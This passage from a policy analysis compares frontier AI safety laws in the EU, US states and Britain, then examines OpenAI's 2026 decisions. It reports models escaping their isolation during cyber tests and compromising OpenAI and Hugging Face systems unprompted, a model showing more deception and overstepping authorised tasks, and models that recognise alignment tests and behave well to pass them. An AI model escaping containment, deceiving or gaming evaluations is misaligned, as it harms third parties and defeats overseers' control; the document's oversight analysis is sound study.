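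ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objects that the law holds companies to their own commitments but includes no systematic way to check compliance, so enforcement depends on journalists, whistleblowers and the suspicions of the state's attorney general. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report by Singer, Bateman and colleagues, is more favourable. It treats the law as a way to gather evidence while nobody yet knows which rules would work. Companies design their own precautions and disclose the evidence for them, and government bodies check their claims.

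The two assessments are more similar than they seem, because Singer and colleagues also want California to strengthen its system for evaluating models and to make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents. Without those improvements, the state can trust what it is told but can't verify much of it.

New York and Illinois have passed similar laws. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), New York will require developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue to publish safety frameworks from January 2027 and report critical incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes the Illinois law as the first in any state to require yearly independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028.

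| Rule | Duty based on listed or defined risks | Duty to give evidence about models or incidents | Who has to show what |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU code | Identify systemic risks and set limits for them | A report on each model before sale | The provider must justify its risks. The AI Office can run its own tests. |
| California | A framework and assessments for catastrophic risk | A report before each new model, and incident reports | The developer must disclose. The state has to find and prove a violation. |
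| New York | A published safety framework | Incident reports within 72 hours | The developer must disclose. |
| Illinois | A framework similar to California's | Yearly audits of the developer from 2028 | An independent auditor checks the developer. |

An aircraft maker must satisfy the regulator before a new design carries passengers. The EU code and SB 53 require no such approval, so the developer decides first and officials may object afterwards. This is faster and avoids writing immature tests into law, but it is poorly suited to a release that nobody can reverse. Definitions of catastrophic risk also vary within a single company. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which covers legal duties, says that the company's Preparedness Framework may define the term differently.

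### Britain's voluntary system

Britain has a strong testing institute, AISI, but no law on frontier AI safety. AISI warns in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) that progress has outpaced several of the practices developers use to manage risk, and that risks now appear earlier, during development. An approval at release would come too late for those risks. AISI wants to work with developers on good practice rather than impose requirements, though that practice could later become formal standards.

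In *Guardrails for growth* (2026), MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee identify ten gaps, including no required safety evidence before release, no independent verification and no power to halt deployment. They point out that voluntary cooperation doesn't guarantee action when AISI and a company disagree about safety. Even with good technical practice, somebody needs the authority to settle such a dispute.

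### OpenAI's decisions in 2026

In July 2026, during internal cybersecurity tests, OpenAI models running with reduced safeguards got past the controls that isolated them. They compromised parts of OpenAI's research systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Nobody had told them to target Hugging Face. This general account comes from OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*.

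OpenAI immediately stopped running its most advanced models with code execution or internet access in its research clusters. One real escape was enough reason to do this, because it showed that the isolation did not work.

The incident also showed the limits of OpenAI's list of risky activities. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains that the company had focused its monitoring on internal use of its best models and on its main reinforcement learning runs, which it considered the highest-risk work. The monitoring did not cover all training runs or all other uses of models with tools. The escape began in evaluations, which fell into neither of the two priority categories.

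The next decision came from a capability evaluation. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out "Critical" cyber ability in Astra, an unreleased model that was not involved in the July incident. A model reaches that level if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a model at the lower "High" level needs adequate safeguards before deployment, while one at the Critical level also needs them during development.

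OpenAI therefore acted because an inability argument had failed, and sensibly did not wait for proof that Astra had the ability. Further tests confirmed that Astra met the threshold, as OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* on 1 September. Waiting for that result would have meant 25 more days of work on Astra without the stricter controls.

The training pause is harder to trace to a single kind of evidence. OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment while it strengthened and attacked its own research environments and extended its monitoring. Its announcement cites both the incident and the evidence about Astra, but Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that a spokesperson said the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". The article adds that this was the company's first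 pause in development over safety. Both kinds of evidence concerned what the models could do and whether their surroundings could contain them, and neither depended on showing that the models usually behave well.

OpenAI used different evidence to decide what could restart. It checked research jobs individually against new security requirements, which apply whatever policy a model follows. It kept its largest planned training run on hold until smaller runs and tests gave more evidence of alignment, meaning that models behave as intended and respond to human oversight. That evidence is weaker, because the larger run may produce a model that behaves differently.

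The new monitoring rules also settle the burden of proof during training. OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of its monitors flagging something. If the alert suggests that a model has broken a critical security boundary, staff should pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false. A fast-moving agent could do a lot of damage in that hour, but the rule is still good because it requires a pause when staff are uncertain. The monitoring adds about 20 per cent to the computing used to run the models it covers.

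OpenAI relied more on the model's behaviour when it released GPT-6 Astra. Martino Lena reports that the model's reasoning had become harder to monitor and that OpenAI deployed it anyway, with alignment as the main safeguard. A safety case that rests on alignment is an argument about one policy, and it shares the weakness of all such arguments.

Evidence of the same kind then led OpenAI to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October (Reuters, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, 2026). Saachi Jain, the company's safety chief, said the model fell short of OpenAI's standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported that it showed more deception and had more difficulty staying within authorised tasks. The news came on 28 September, the day OpenAI published its guidelines for safety documents during training.

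Alignment tests give stronger grounds for stopping a release than for approving one. Suppose a badly behaved model fails such a test only half the time, because it often recognises the test and behaves well, while a well-behaved model fails one time in 20. If an approver starts with even odds, a failure raises the chance that the model is badly behaved to 91 per cent, while a pass lowers it only to 34 per cent.

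OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. An outsider checking whether OpenAI had fixed the problem would need results from the same tests on both models, and some assurance that the newer one hadn't just become better at recognising the tests. In *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published that month, OpenAI announced that Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire would independently assess its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring. Under the Preparedness Framework, however, an internal group recommends what safeguards a release needs, OpenAI's leaders accept or reject the advice, and a committee of its board oversees them.
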